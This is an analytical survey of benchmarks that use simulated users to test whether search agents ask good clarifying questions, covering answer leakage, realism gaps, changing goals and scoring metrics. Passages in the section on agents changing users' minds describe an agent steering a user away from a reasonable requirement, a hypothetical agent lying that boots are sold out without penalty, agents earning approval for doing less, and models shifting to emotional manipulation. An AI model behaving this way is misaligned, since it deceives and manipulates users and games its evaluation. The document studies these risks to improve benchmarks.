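IDRBench's simulated user answers from the target report and is prompted to steer the agent towards a report "as similar as possible to the expected report". It must not reveal that the target report exists, invent requirements, or pick one of the agent's options just because the agent offered it. If the agent asks about something minor, the simulated user should redirect it to the report's main focus.

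In an example in the prompt, the agent asks whether to focus on upfront infrastructure costs or total cost of ownership. The recommended reply is that cost is not the main concern, and that the user wants a practical comparison of GPU acceleration techniques and how they scale with different model architectures. So the agent asks the wrong question and still learns what the report is about. In Clarify-Then-Search, it would have learned nothing. IDRBench is therefore quite a weak test of whether an agent can find the right question, though it does test whether the agent asks at all and how it uses the reply.

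This arrangement risks leakage, because the simulated user has access to the text that determines the score. If it revealed the report's findings, the agent's score would rise without better research. It could also reveal the report's outline, and the agent would then cover the right topics in the right proportions without working out what the user cares about.

In one of several checks, Feng and colleagues found that the longest run of words a reply shared with the target report averaged 4.62 words on the English tasks, so the simulated user was not copying sentences. They also report a mean score of 0.021 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence two texts share. This score is weaker evidence, because a short reply always scores low against a long report. An 80-word reply copied word for word from a 3,000-word report would score only about 0.05.

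They then had GPT-5.5 classify all 1,816 replies. It found that 38, or 2.1 percent, gave away content that the report should assert, such as a conclusion or a ranking. It classed the rest as clarifying preferences, a category that includes scope, priorities and format. But the benchmark scores an agent partly on whether it covers the same aspects as the target, so a reply about scope can be proper and still reveal the outline. In another check, the simulated user read only a summary with 10 to 20 percent of the original material. Over 30 tasks, the average scores of three agents fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The replies evidently depend little on the report's details, but a summary would still contain the outline.

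Replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user made little difference either. Each of three agents' scores stayed within about 1.1 points across the three versions. This shows that the results don't depend on a quirk of GPT-5.1, but it is weak evidence about leakage, because all three models worked from the same report under the same instructions.

In the most informative check, two people answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks without seeing the simulated user's replies. The agent's average score was 71.25 without interaction, 76.76 with human replies and 78.42 with simulated ones, so human replies produced about three quarters of the gain that simulated replies did. The difference could mean that the simulated user leaked a little information, or that GPT-5.1 simply wrote more careful replies than the two volunteers, but ten tasks with a single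 agent are too few to tell which.

### How simulated users differ from people

Deng and colleagues also compared their simulated user with people. Two annotators each answered 100 of the agents' questions from the hidden context with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Cohen's kappa, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.756 between GPT-4o and one annotator and 0.693 with the other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measured agreement among all three, was 0.707. GPT-4o therefore applies the rule about as a person would. The check does not show that people would follow such a rule without being told to, since the annotators had the same three answers to choose from and never talked to an agent.

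Studies of whole conversations come from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with flights and online orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, three per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the complicated instructions.

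The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's messages. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. People also complained when something went wrong ("This is ridiculous"), while the models tended to politely suggest another approach.

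The five search benchmarks do not necessarily inflate their scores in the same way. A τ-bench customer makes the task easier mainly by volunteering information, which the disclosure rules in most of the search benchmarks forbid. The game buyer does the opposite, withholding something that a real person would mention at the first opportunity. Some search benchmarks may therefore underestimate how well an agent would do with people. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to web search or research tasks.

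The patience probably does carry over. None of the five simulated users gets annoyed, and those in *VibeSearchBench* are instructed never to give up. An agent can therefore take 15 messages to find out something simple without losing the user's goodwill.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, covering style, how much information users give at once, how they clarify, how they react to errors, how they rate the agent and how often the agent succeeds. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1, which IDRBench uses to simulate users, scored 73.5, and GPT-4o, which InteractComp uses, scored 71.2. When the team gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to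 64.6, although some of its habits became more human.

How closely a simulated user resembles a person also depends on the person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users stood in least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They also made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

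### Whether the simulated user changes the ranking

Many readers of a benchmark care more about which model is best than about the exact scores. If simulated users made every agent look 10 points better, the ranking would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether simulated users preserve the ranking, because people in their study talked to only one agent. The distortion that Seshadri and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt that they do. An agent whose advantage lies in hard tasks would lose part of it with simulated users, and a rival that does well on moderately difficult tasks would gain.

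Swapping the model that plays the user provides indirect evidence. On 50 InteractComp questions, Deng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with each agent's own model. GPT-5 rose from 14 to 20 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 6 to 10, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 10 to 6, which took it from joint second place to fourth among five models. But with only 50 questions, each of these changes amounts to two or three answers. In IDRBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 when GPT-5.1 played the user, and slightly behind when either of the other two simulated users did. Near-ties like this one depend on the choice of simulated user, but there is no sign so far that large differences do.

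A model may also score higher when it plays the user itself. All five benchmarks test either the model that plays the user or another model from the same family. IDRBench's swap of user models is evidence against this effect, at least for GPT-5.1, which scored 76.96 with itself as the user, 77.15 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77.11 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The question is more pressing in Clarify-Then-Search, where ERNIE-4.5-Turbo plays the user, rewrites the query, extracts the reference nuggets and grades the result. ERNIE also came first among the seven tested models when each could ask three questions. Huang and colleagues tried GPT and Claude as graders, and GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of ERNIE, but they ran this check only in the setting where each model could ask one question. They also report that changing the model behind the simulated user moderately affected how often it answered "unknown".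 ERNIE may have asked the best three questions, but it would be good to see the result with a different model as the user.

### Users who are vague, contradictory or off the point

The simulated users in the five benchmarks are honest and consistent. DiscoBench's opening questions can contain a false description, but the user corrects it as soon as the agent asks. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, test what happens when the replies themselves are the problem. Their 6,120 dialogues contain six types of user:

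- Precise users supply exactly the missing detail.
- Vague users say things like "Sort of, I guess."
- Off-focus users change the subject.
- Contradictory users say that something is urgent and then that there is no rush.
- Factually wrong users give false information.
- Refusing users decline to explain and may tell the assistant to get on with it.

At each turn, the model under test decides whether to ask again or to answer. It should normally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four kinds of reply. Ten models tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the dialogues grew longer.

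Luo and colleagues describe the ideal behaviour in terms of slots, the pieces of information a request needs, such as a destination or a budget. Each slot is unfilled, filled or in conflict, and the assistant should stop asking once every required slot is filled and none is in conflict. The main search benchmarks hardly test conflicts, because each simulated user works from one fixed text. Believing whatever it hears last does an agent no harm with such a user, but would lead it to make mistakes with a person who first says "under $500" and later admires an $800 model.

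The models in ClarifyMT-Bench do no searching, so the benchmark can't show how a bad decision would affect a search. Language models wrote the users' replies to fit the six types, which are based on general dimensions such as truthfulness and cooperativeness, not on counts of what people say. Few people are contradictory throughout a conversation, and most are probably precise about some things and vague about others. Even so, adding a user who is sometimes vague to one of the search benchmarks would be an easy improvement.

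### Why benchmarks simulate users anyway

Testing agents with people at the scale of these benchmarks would be very expensive. In *VibeSearchBench*, seven models attempt 200 tasks three times each, and each attempt contains about 14 user messages. That is roughly 60,000 messages with ReAct alone, and a person would have to wait before each one while the agent searched. The study by Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people for about 500 conversations with a single agent.

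People are also hard to reuse. Somebody who has played the game buyer once knows what the agent should ask, and may help the next agent along or get bored and answer carelessly. DAPLab's *VISTA*, a Columbia University toolkit for simulating users, is based on the argument that simulation lets researchers repeat a scenario and compare agents without needing a person for every run. Repeated runs can still differ. Huang and colleagues set their simulated user's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies at random, to 0, but Deng and colleagues set theirs to 1. Deng and colleagues asked their simulated user the same questions three times and report that its behaviour was stable.

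Control may be the best argument for simulated users. Deng and colleagues could change only the reply format, which showed that the format accounts for nearly half of GPT-5's free-form score. Huang and colleagues could ensure that details reached the search only through questions. Neither experiment would be nearly as clean with people, who don't confine themselves to three answers or to the exact wording of a hidden query.

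Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers use simulated users to compare many agents, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and report whether the ranking holds. IDRBench's seven agents ask for feedback between one and five times per task, about 2.6 times on average, so repeating the ten-task comparison with all of them would require only around 180 human replies. That would be too few to separate models with similar scores, but enough to show whether the ranking reverses when people replace the simulated user.

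## Goals that form or change during the conversation

The five main benchmarks assume that the user has a complete goal from the start and that the agent only has to draw it out. Real goals are often less settled. Suppose somebody asks an assistant for good hiking boots. The request could be vague for three different reasons:

- The hiker has a goal but has not stated it. They have wide feet and a limit of $150, and would say so if the agent asked.
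- The hiker discovers part of the goal on seeing results. They have never heard of lug depth, the depth of a boot's tread. After comparing two boots, they learn that deep lugs grip better in mud and decide that they want them.
- The hiker revises the goal. They asked for waterproof boots for Scotland, but now they are going to Arizona and want boots that let air through. The agent's shortlist of waterproof boots has become useless.

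*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) gives a test for separating revisions from additions. Let S_pre be the set of requirements before a message and S_post the set after it. The goal has drifted if S_pre ⊈ S_post, meaning that at least one old requirement is gone. For example, if a user who asked for waterproof boots under $150 adds "deep lugs", the goal has not drifted, and the agent can filter the boots it already has. Replacing "waterproof" with "breathable" is drift because it removes a requirement, and the right boots may be among those the agent rejected earlier.

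### What theories of searching imply about hidden goals

Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) distinguishes four levels of a library user's question. The visceral need is a dissatisfaction the person may be unable to put into words. The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's mind, and the formalised need is a clear statement of it. The compromised need is what the person actually asks, phrased to suit what they think the library can provide. A good reference librarian works back from the compromised question to the need behind it. A benchmark's hidden goal resembles a formalised need, which the user has already worked out, so the benchmark tests only part of this negotiation.

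Nicholas Belkin, in *Anomalous States of Knowledge as a Basis for Information Retrieval* (1980), argued that people search because something is missing or doesn't fit in what they know, and that they usually can't specify what would fix it. If he is right, an agent can't always learn what users want by asking them directly. For example, a hiker who doesn't know how deep the lugs on a boot should be can't answer a question about lug depth. A simulated user who can answer every question about the hidden goal would therefore know more than real users usually do.

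Marcia Bates compared searching to picking berries in *The Design of Browsing and Berrypicking Techniques for the Online Search Interface* (1989). People collect useful pieces of information one at a time, and each piece can change what they look for next. Two hikers who make the same request for boots could see different pairs and end up with different, equally sensible goals. A single answer key would mark one of those goals wrong and give no credit for anything useful that a hiker picked up along the way.

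*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) draws on 1990s research on consumer choice by Baruch Fischhoff and by James Bettman and colleagues, who argued that people construct preferences while choosing instead of retrieving them from memory. If so, the examples an agent chooses to show partly determine what the user comes to prefer, and an answer key written beforehand describes only one of the goals the conversation could have produced.

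Fixed hidden goals are still useful, because people do know some of what they want. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. Nobody could state a preference on all ten without help. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples, and 75 percent of the time after asking for a technical explanation. But the study counted any written preference, so it doesn't show how firmly people held these new opinions.

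To see which of the three situations a benchmark tests, it helps to ask whether anything the agent does can change the correct answer.

### UserBench and the gradual release of fixed preferences

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *UserBench* to test agents with users whose intent "emerges and evolves across interaction". The agent plans a trip involving two to four of five travel aspects: flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The user's opening message gives only basic trip details. The user already has specific preferences, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed, but only ever hints at them. A user who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is packed and they like to minimise transit time. The team wrote 902 such hints for 82 preferences.

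GPT-4o plays the user and sorts each of the agent's messages into one of four types:

- A concrete question about a preference the user holds gets a hint at that preference.
- A concrete question about anything else gets the reply that the user has no specific preference there "yet".
- A broad question, such as whether the user has any preferences for the car, gets a request to be more specific.
- Ordinary conversation gets an ordinary reply.

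If the agent goes three turns without a successful question, the user volunteers a hint about a randomly chosen preference. The agent has 20 turns in total. It searches a prepared database, and the benchmark deliberately makes every fifth search fail. For each travel aspect, three options satisfy all the preferences, ten violate at least one, and five are noise, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two score 0.8, and everything else scores 0.

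In the main setting, where the agent picks one option per aspect, GPT-4o had the highest average score (0.329). Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences by asking (26.3 percent), and the user volunteered another 7.9 percent. Qian and colleagues conclude that even the best models uncover fewer than 30 percent of preferences by asking. This is true in the main setting, but Claude reached 30.7 percent when agents could submit several options per aspect. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710 in that second setting, even though the share of preferences it uncovered by asking fell from 24.1 to 13.1 percent. Its score probably rose because it covered more possibilities, not because it understood the user better.

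The low percentages are partly due to the rules. One question can reveal at most one preference, and a broad question reveals nothing. A real traveller asked about car preferences would probably name two or three.

The preferences in UserBench never change. The team combined them at random and generated the matching travel options before any conversation began. If the agent shows the user a hotel with a rooftop pool, the user can't start wanting a pool. No preference forms later, although the "yet" in the standard reply suggests that one might. UserBench therefore tests whether an agent can uncover an unstated goal from indirect hints, and the evolving intent amounts to the gradual disclosure of fixed preferences.

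*VibeSearchBench* has a similar gap between its argument and its design. It argues that agents should alternate between searching and asking because users form preferences as they see results, but its script fixes the user's needs and their order, and the reference graph is complete before the agent's first search. An agent that found the game buyer a wonderful 2024 game could not change the buyer's preference for a 2025 release. The needs may have formed naturally when an expert acted out the original conversation, but every agent then has to guide the user through those same needs in the same order.

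### Preferences that wait for the right example

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing discovery. Saracay and colleagues, who use hiking boots as an example, built CoShop around users who can't answer every question. They borrow a distinction from economics between search, experience and credence features of products. People can judge search features, such as price, without help. They need to see examples to judge experience features, and they need technical knowledge to judge credence features, such as a boot's lug depth.

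In CoShop, the user may not yet have preferences about every feature that could matter, and the agent can help them form more during the conversation. Asking about a search feature is enough for the user to form a preference about it, but the agent has to show an example for an experience feature and give an explanation for a credence feature. After at most five turns of conversation, the agent searches more thoroughly and recommends five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences formed so far. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the target item, so it can recommend the target and still fail because the user hasn't formed the preferences needed to recognise it.

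Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3 percent when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 percent with users who could answer every question and 27.7 percent with users who needed examples or explanations for some features. The agents asked many questions but rarely explained anything. Replacing their descriptions of items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 36 to 46 percent. Some of the remaining failures may come from the model that interpreted the agents' messages, which was only 74 percent accurate on questions.

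*AcCoRD* (2026) covers shopping and travel, with travel tasks adapted from UserBench. It includes "triggered" preferences, which the simulated user reveals only after the agent mentions the relevant attribute. For example, someone buying running shoes may not know about carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has one. It also includes preferences that nothing in the database can satisfy, for which the user has a fallback. The table shows how well agents satisfied each kind of preference on average, from 0 to 1, in the tasks they completed.

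| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Unstated but flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Triggered by information | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

*AcCoRD* concludes that triggered preferences are the hardest for all models in both domains. That is clear in shopping, although the 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 such preferences. But in travel, three of the five models scored lower on impossible wishes than on triggered preferences under the standard prompt.

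In both benchmarks, discovery can have only one outcome. CoShop's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly, and its features determine everything the simulated user can come to want. Users never forget or revise a preference. An agent that persuaded CoShop's user to choose better boots than the ones the real person bought would fail the task. In *AcCoRD*'s travel tasks, a language model wrote each triggered preference so that the correct option satisfied it and the three closest alternatives did not.

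### Requirements that the user takes back

In some benchmarks, the user's goals change without undoing the agent's earlier work. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) uses customer-service tasks. For example, a bank customer might prove their identity, then ask about transactions, and finally dispute a charge. The simulated customer works through a preset list of goals, and no new goal reverses the last. An agent "recovers" from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human, even if it never completes that goal. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent.

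In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through web tasks to add, correct or remove a detail. They built each case from an existing task, so that the opening request and the interruptions together mean the same as the original task and its answer key still applies. A correction therefore fixes a mistake in the opening request without changing the underlying goal. Agents that never received the correction almost always failed, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on over half of the tasks within about 15 actions of receiving it.

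*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests real reversals with a benchmark called IntentFlux, in which users replace some values and withdraw some constraints. The benchmark includes a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent that still follows it loses marks. The test set has 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics, database queries and summaries. Eight models each fully solved 58 to 64 percent of the tasks when given the final request directly, but only 18 to 26 percent after the dialogues with the most changes.

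Dialogue length explains little of the drop. The average score was 0.778 for a direct request, 0.734 in a control with equally many turns but no changes, and 0.469 with changes. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the exact final requirements at the end of a changing dialogue, its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still far below 0.778. The old requirements apparently interfered even when the model had a correct list. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found substantial drops across model families when users revised or redirected their requests.

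Contradictions don't always hurt performance. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) found that models followed a preference better when an earlier message had contradicted it than when it was the only preference in the conversation. Keeping track of one conflict may be much easier than solving a programming task whose requirements have changed several times.

The closest of these tests to web search is in *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a traveller wants a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and rules out overnight flights after seeing the first results. The traveller later accepts overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more, so the agent has to check prices to know which rule applies. Each change comes when the agent completes a stage of the task, such as the initial search. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, fully completed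 between 28 and 43 percent of the 181 tasks.

Replacing a requirement was not consistently harder for the agents than adding one. On the shorter tasks, Claude satisfied 86 percent of requirements when the user only added some and 70 percent when the user replaced some. On the longer tasks, the figures were 48 and 57 percent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, restarting the browser after each change lowered the score from 0.647 to 0.586. Combining the instructions into one updated request and continuing without a restart raised it to 0.718.

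Restarting would have been much less of a disadvantage if the changes had made most of the earlier work worthless. They didn't because users in this benchmark can replace preferences such as colour or price range, but never the product or destination. The hiker could switch from waterproof boots to breathable ones, for example, but not from boots to a kayak.

### When the agent changes the user's mind

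In the benchmarks with revised goals described so far, the researchers decide in advance what the user will change. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, the agent's questions can influence what changes. Each task has a network of alternative goals that the researchers have checked for feasibility. If the agent asks about a topic on which the goal could change, the user may switch to one of these alternatives without saying so. For example, asking the hiker about colour could make the hiker reconsider it. Each task allows a limited number of changes, including those prompted by questions, so agents that ask more do not face more changes overall.

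On the shopping tasks, an agent that never asked questions succeeded 45.9 percent of the time after a change, compared with 53.3 percent for the best questioning strategy. The team also analysed 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent. Where the two judges agreed, 23.7 percent of sessions showed a mismatch between the request and the user's intent. That includes ordinary misunderstandings, so it doesn't show how often people change their minds.

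Even here, the agent can influence only which topic the user reconsiders, whereas a real assistant can also push the user towards a particular choice. For example, an assistant that struggles to find waterproof boots in a wide size for under $150 might tell the hiker that most people don't need waterproofing, and the hiker might give in.

A fixed hidden goal would penalise this kind of steering, because "waterproof" stays in the answer key whatever the hiker says later. IDRBench's rule against accepting an option just because the agent offered it also guards against it. But fixed goals are unrealistic, and they penalise good advice too. If the hiker is going to Arizona and waterproof boots would be too hot, the agent is right to say so, but it loses the same marks.

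If the grader instead used the user's final goal, both agents would get full marks, even though one did less work after talking the hiker out of a reasonable requirement. Using the simulated user's approval as the score could be even worse. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In two simulated replays, the user was about equally positive whether the agent delivered files or only prompts. This is a single example, but it suggests that an agent may win approval for doing less without even having to persuade the user to ask for less.

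*AcCoRD* partly solves this problem. A fallback earns full credit only where the researchers have made the original wish impossible. If a preference is flexible, leaving it unmet earns partial credit, in an amount the researchers set in advance. An agent that falsely claimed waterproof boots were sold out might learn that the hiker was flexible. It would not earn full credit for leaving the wish unmet, but it would not lose marks for lying either.

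None of these benchmarks measures steering directly. *CogManip* (2026) tested manipulation in settings other than search by giving models goals such as pushing the user towards a particular option or prolonging the conversation. Given such goals, DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted towards emotional control. Search agents aren't normally given these instructions, but training them on scores based on the user's final goal could reward similar behaviour.

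A benchmark could test for steering with pairs of tasks. In the first task, no waterproof boots exist in the hiker's size and budget, while in the second they exist but are hard to find. A good agent would suggest a compromise in the first and keep searching in the second. The hiker might end up with the same boots either way, so the grader would also have to check what the agent had searched for before it told the hiker to compromise.

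## Measuring whether an agent asks, and whether its questions help

An agent asked only for "good hiking boots" needs three skills. It has to notice that something important is missing, choose a question that the hiker can answer and whose answer affects which boots are suitable, and stop asking once more questions would not improve the result. An agent can have one of these skills without the others. One agent may ask excellent questions but only rarely, while another may ask constantly about things the hiker doesn't care about. Both could recommend the same wrong boots, so a score for the final answer cannot show which skill an agent lacks.

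The benchmarks measure different mixes of the three.

| Benchmark | Noticing | Choosing a question | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoBench | Detection F1, which also requires the right question | Share of questions that hit the ambiguity, and share that lead to a correct step | Needless questions at clear steps |
| InteractComp | Share of rounds used for questions | Usefulness of questions, on 50 tasks | Answering too early, but not asking too much |
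| Clarify-Then-Search | Not tested, because the model must ask | Share of questions the user can answer, and the gain in the final score | Not tested, because the number of questions is fixed |
| *VibeSearchBench* | Not measured separately | Share of user messages that dismiss a question | Share of user messages that send the agent back to unfinished work |

### Detection and question quality in DiscoBench

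DiscoBench has the most detailed measures. Tao and colleagues classify what the agent does at each checkpoint it reaches. In the question about Pathea Games, the words "won an award" fit two games, so that checkpoint is ambiguous, while the next one, about the publisher of the game's predecessor, is clear. There are four possible outcomes:

- A hit: the checkpoint is ambiguous, and the agent asks about the ambiguity, for example by asking which of the two games the user means.
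- A miss: the checkpoint is ambiguous, and the agent either asks nothing or asks about something else.
- A false alarm: the checkpoint is clear, but the agent asks anyway.
- A correct silence: the checkpoint is clear, and the agent gets on with the search.

Precision is hits / (hits + false alarms), and recall is hits / (hits + misses). Detection F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Despite its name, it depends on how well an agent asks as well as on whether it notices an ambiguity, because an agent that suspects an ambiguity but asks a badly aimed question is scored a miss, just like an agent that suspects nothing.

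Two further scores cover only the checkpoints where the agent asked something. Question accuracy is the share of these checkpoints where it asked about the real ambiguity. The clarification-to-advance rate is the share where it did so and then got the step right. The table shows both scores under a "guided" prompt, which warns the agent that questions may be ambiguous, and a "neutral" prompt, which does not.

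| Model | Prompt | Detection F1 | Question accuracy | Advance rate | Questions per task | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Neutral | 64.5 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 0.81 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guided | 75.6 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 1.40 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Neutral | 48.9 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 0.58 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Guided | 68.9 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 1.05 | 38.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Neutral | 39.6 | 78.6 | 60.7 | 0.61 | 16.1 |
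| MiniMax-M2.7 | Guided | 52.4 | 83.5 | 66.5 | 1.10 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Neutral | 16.0 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 0.07 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Guided | 51.8 | 90.8 | 85.1 | 0.42 | 14.6 |

Tao and colleagues use Qwen3.6-Max and MiniMax-M2.7 to argue that knowing when to ask and asking well are distinct abilities. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen had the highest question accuracy of all eleven models and by far the lowest detection F1. Its scores imply a recall of about 9 percent, compared with about 25 percent for MiniMax.

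The 94.7 percent figure is unreliable, though, because Qwen asked only about 15 questions in the whole benchmark, or 0.07 per task. One more bad question would have lowered it by 6 or 7 points. Qwen may also have asked only where the ambiguity was obvious. The guided prompt gives better evidence. With it, Qwen asked about six times as many questions, and 90.8 percent of them still addressed the ambiguity, so it does seem to ask good questions, even if it asks few.

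MiniMax's questions are only part of its problem. After asking the right question, it got the step right 77 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Qwen (advance rate divided by question accuracy). In the other 23 percent of cases, MiniMax had the clue and still answered wrongly, possibly because it didn't search again or misread the results.

Question accuracy was at least 78.6 percent for every model under both prompts, so needless or misdirected questions were fairly rare. Models lost most of their detection score by not asking when they should have. They were better at spotting false descriptions, such as the invented country "Land of Hajimi", than descriptions that fit several things. This is probably because a search for a nonexistent country finds nothing, whereas a search for an award-winning game finds one even if the user meant another.

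Changing the prompt can easily correct much of the failure to ask. Across the ten models with valid results under both prompts, average detection F1 rose from 45.3 with the neutral prompt to 64.9 with the guided one. Even the neutral prompt tells agents to call the question tool when search results are "insufficient to uniquely identify the answer", so the lower figure probably overstates how often the same models would ask without such an instruction. Average final accuracy rose much less, from 28.6 to 33.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell slightly.

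### Searching, asking and guessing

Tao and colleagues also grouped agents' behaviour at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that nine models had all reached. They set the threshold between light and heavy searching at three searches, the median for successful attempts in which the agent asked no question.

| Behaviour | Share of checkpoints, by model | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then ask | 23–55% | 93.4% |
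| Guess after at most three searches | 19–52% | 56.5% |
| Guess after more than three searches | 16–53% | 51.9% |
| Ask before searching | 0–5% | Too rare to compare |

The difference between pass rates of about 55 and 93 percent can't be attributed to asking alone, because the agents chose their own behaviour and the checkpoints in one group may be easier than those in another. The reward for asking is also built in, since the right question unlocks a clue that a language model generated to resolve exactly that ambiguity and that annotators checked was enough. The 93.4 percent pass rate therefore shows mainly that the clues work and that agents can use them. A real user might half-remember the prize or not know it at all.

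Tao and colleagues call heavy searching followed by a guess a major failure mode, in which the agent has found several candidates but doesn't ask the user about them. This is plausible, but the lower pass rate compared with quick guessing is weak evidence for it. Hard checkpoints presumably attract more searching, which would lower the pass rate even if the searching helped. The gap between the two kinds of guess was also under 5 points for six of the nine models, and it was reversed for MiniMax. Most of the groups had at most a few dozen checkpoints. The results do support the conclusion that extra searching did little to settle what the user meant.

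The benchmark could get a cleaner answer by disabling the question tool at a randomly chosen half of the ambiguous checkpoints and comparing pass rates between the two halves. This would still measure the value of a perfect clue, but the agent's choice of where to ask would no longer bias the comparison.

### What happens when agents have to ask

In the standard setting of InteractComp (Deng et al.), agents choose whether to use a round to ask a question. GLM-4.5 asked questions in 0.25 percent of its rounds and GPT-4o-mini in 74 percent, yet both answered about 7 percent of tasks correctly. Across all 17 models, the correlation between how often a model asks and its accuracy is only about 0.24. Without GPT-4o-mini it rises to about 0.62, which suggests that models that ask more generally do better, but that a weak model can ask many questions without benefiting.

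A check on 50 tasks suggests the same thing. GPT-4o-mini asked 269 questions, of which 21.5 percent counted as useful. GPT-5 asked 113, of which 38.1 percent counted as useful.

Deng and colleagues also report that models that ask more are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their accuracy. To calculate calibration error, they sort answers into five bands by confidence and average the gaps between each band's mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. GPT-5's error was 68.67 points. If it was overconfident in every band, its average confidence was about 82 percent and its accuracy was 14 percent. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest error, at 37.44 points.

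The correlation between asking and calibration error comes almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini, and is close to zero among the other 16 models. For example, OpenAI's o3 used only 15 percent of its rounds for questions but was well calibrated by the standards of this test (an error of 41.96), while DeepSeek-R1 used 45 percent and was badly calibrated (77.00).

In the forced-questioning experiment, agents had to ask a minimum number of questions, from 2 to 10, before answering. The table compares their results with those of agents that could ask as often as they liked within 20 rounds. All runs used a sample of 50 tasks.

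| Model | Questions per task by choice | Accuracy by choice | Accuracy as the required minimum rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.90 | 20% | 24%, 20%, 32%, 40%, 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.54 | 10% | 20%, 22%, 22%, 16%, 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 8% | 12%, 12%, 10%, 16%, 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 8% | 4%, 4%, 2%, 6%, 2% |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20 to 40 percent, and Deng and colleagues conclude that it had an ability to ask that it didn't use. The sample was small, so the rise amounts to only ten more correct answers, and a 95 percent confidence interval for it would run from roughly 2 to 38 points. An increase is still believable, because a larger test also found a higher score when GPT-5 had to rely on asking. On all 210 questions, it scored 13.73 percent when it could both search and ask, and 25.24 percent when it could ask but not search, presumably because it asked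 more once it could no longer search.

Forcing more questions did not help GPT-4o-mini, which already asked more than the other models without being forced, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4 only a little. When Deng and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, they attributed 70.5 percent of GPT-5's failures to answering with hardly any interaction. Claude Sonnet 4 failed mainly because it settled on a wrong candidate despite having asked and searched (87.8 percent). A rule such as "always ask at least eight questions" therefore addresses a problem that only some models have, and it would be unpleasant for users.

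### Has the ability to ask stagnated?

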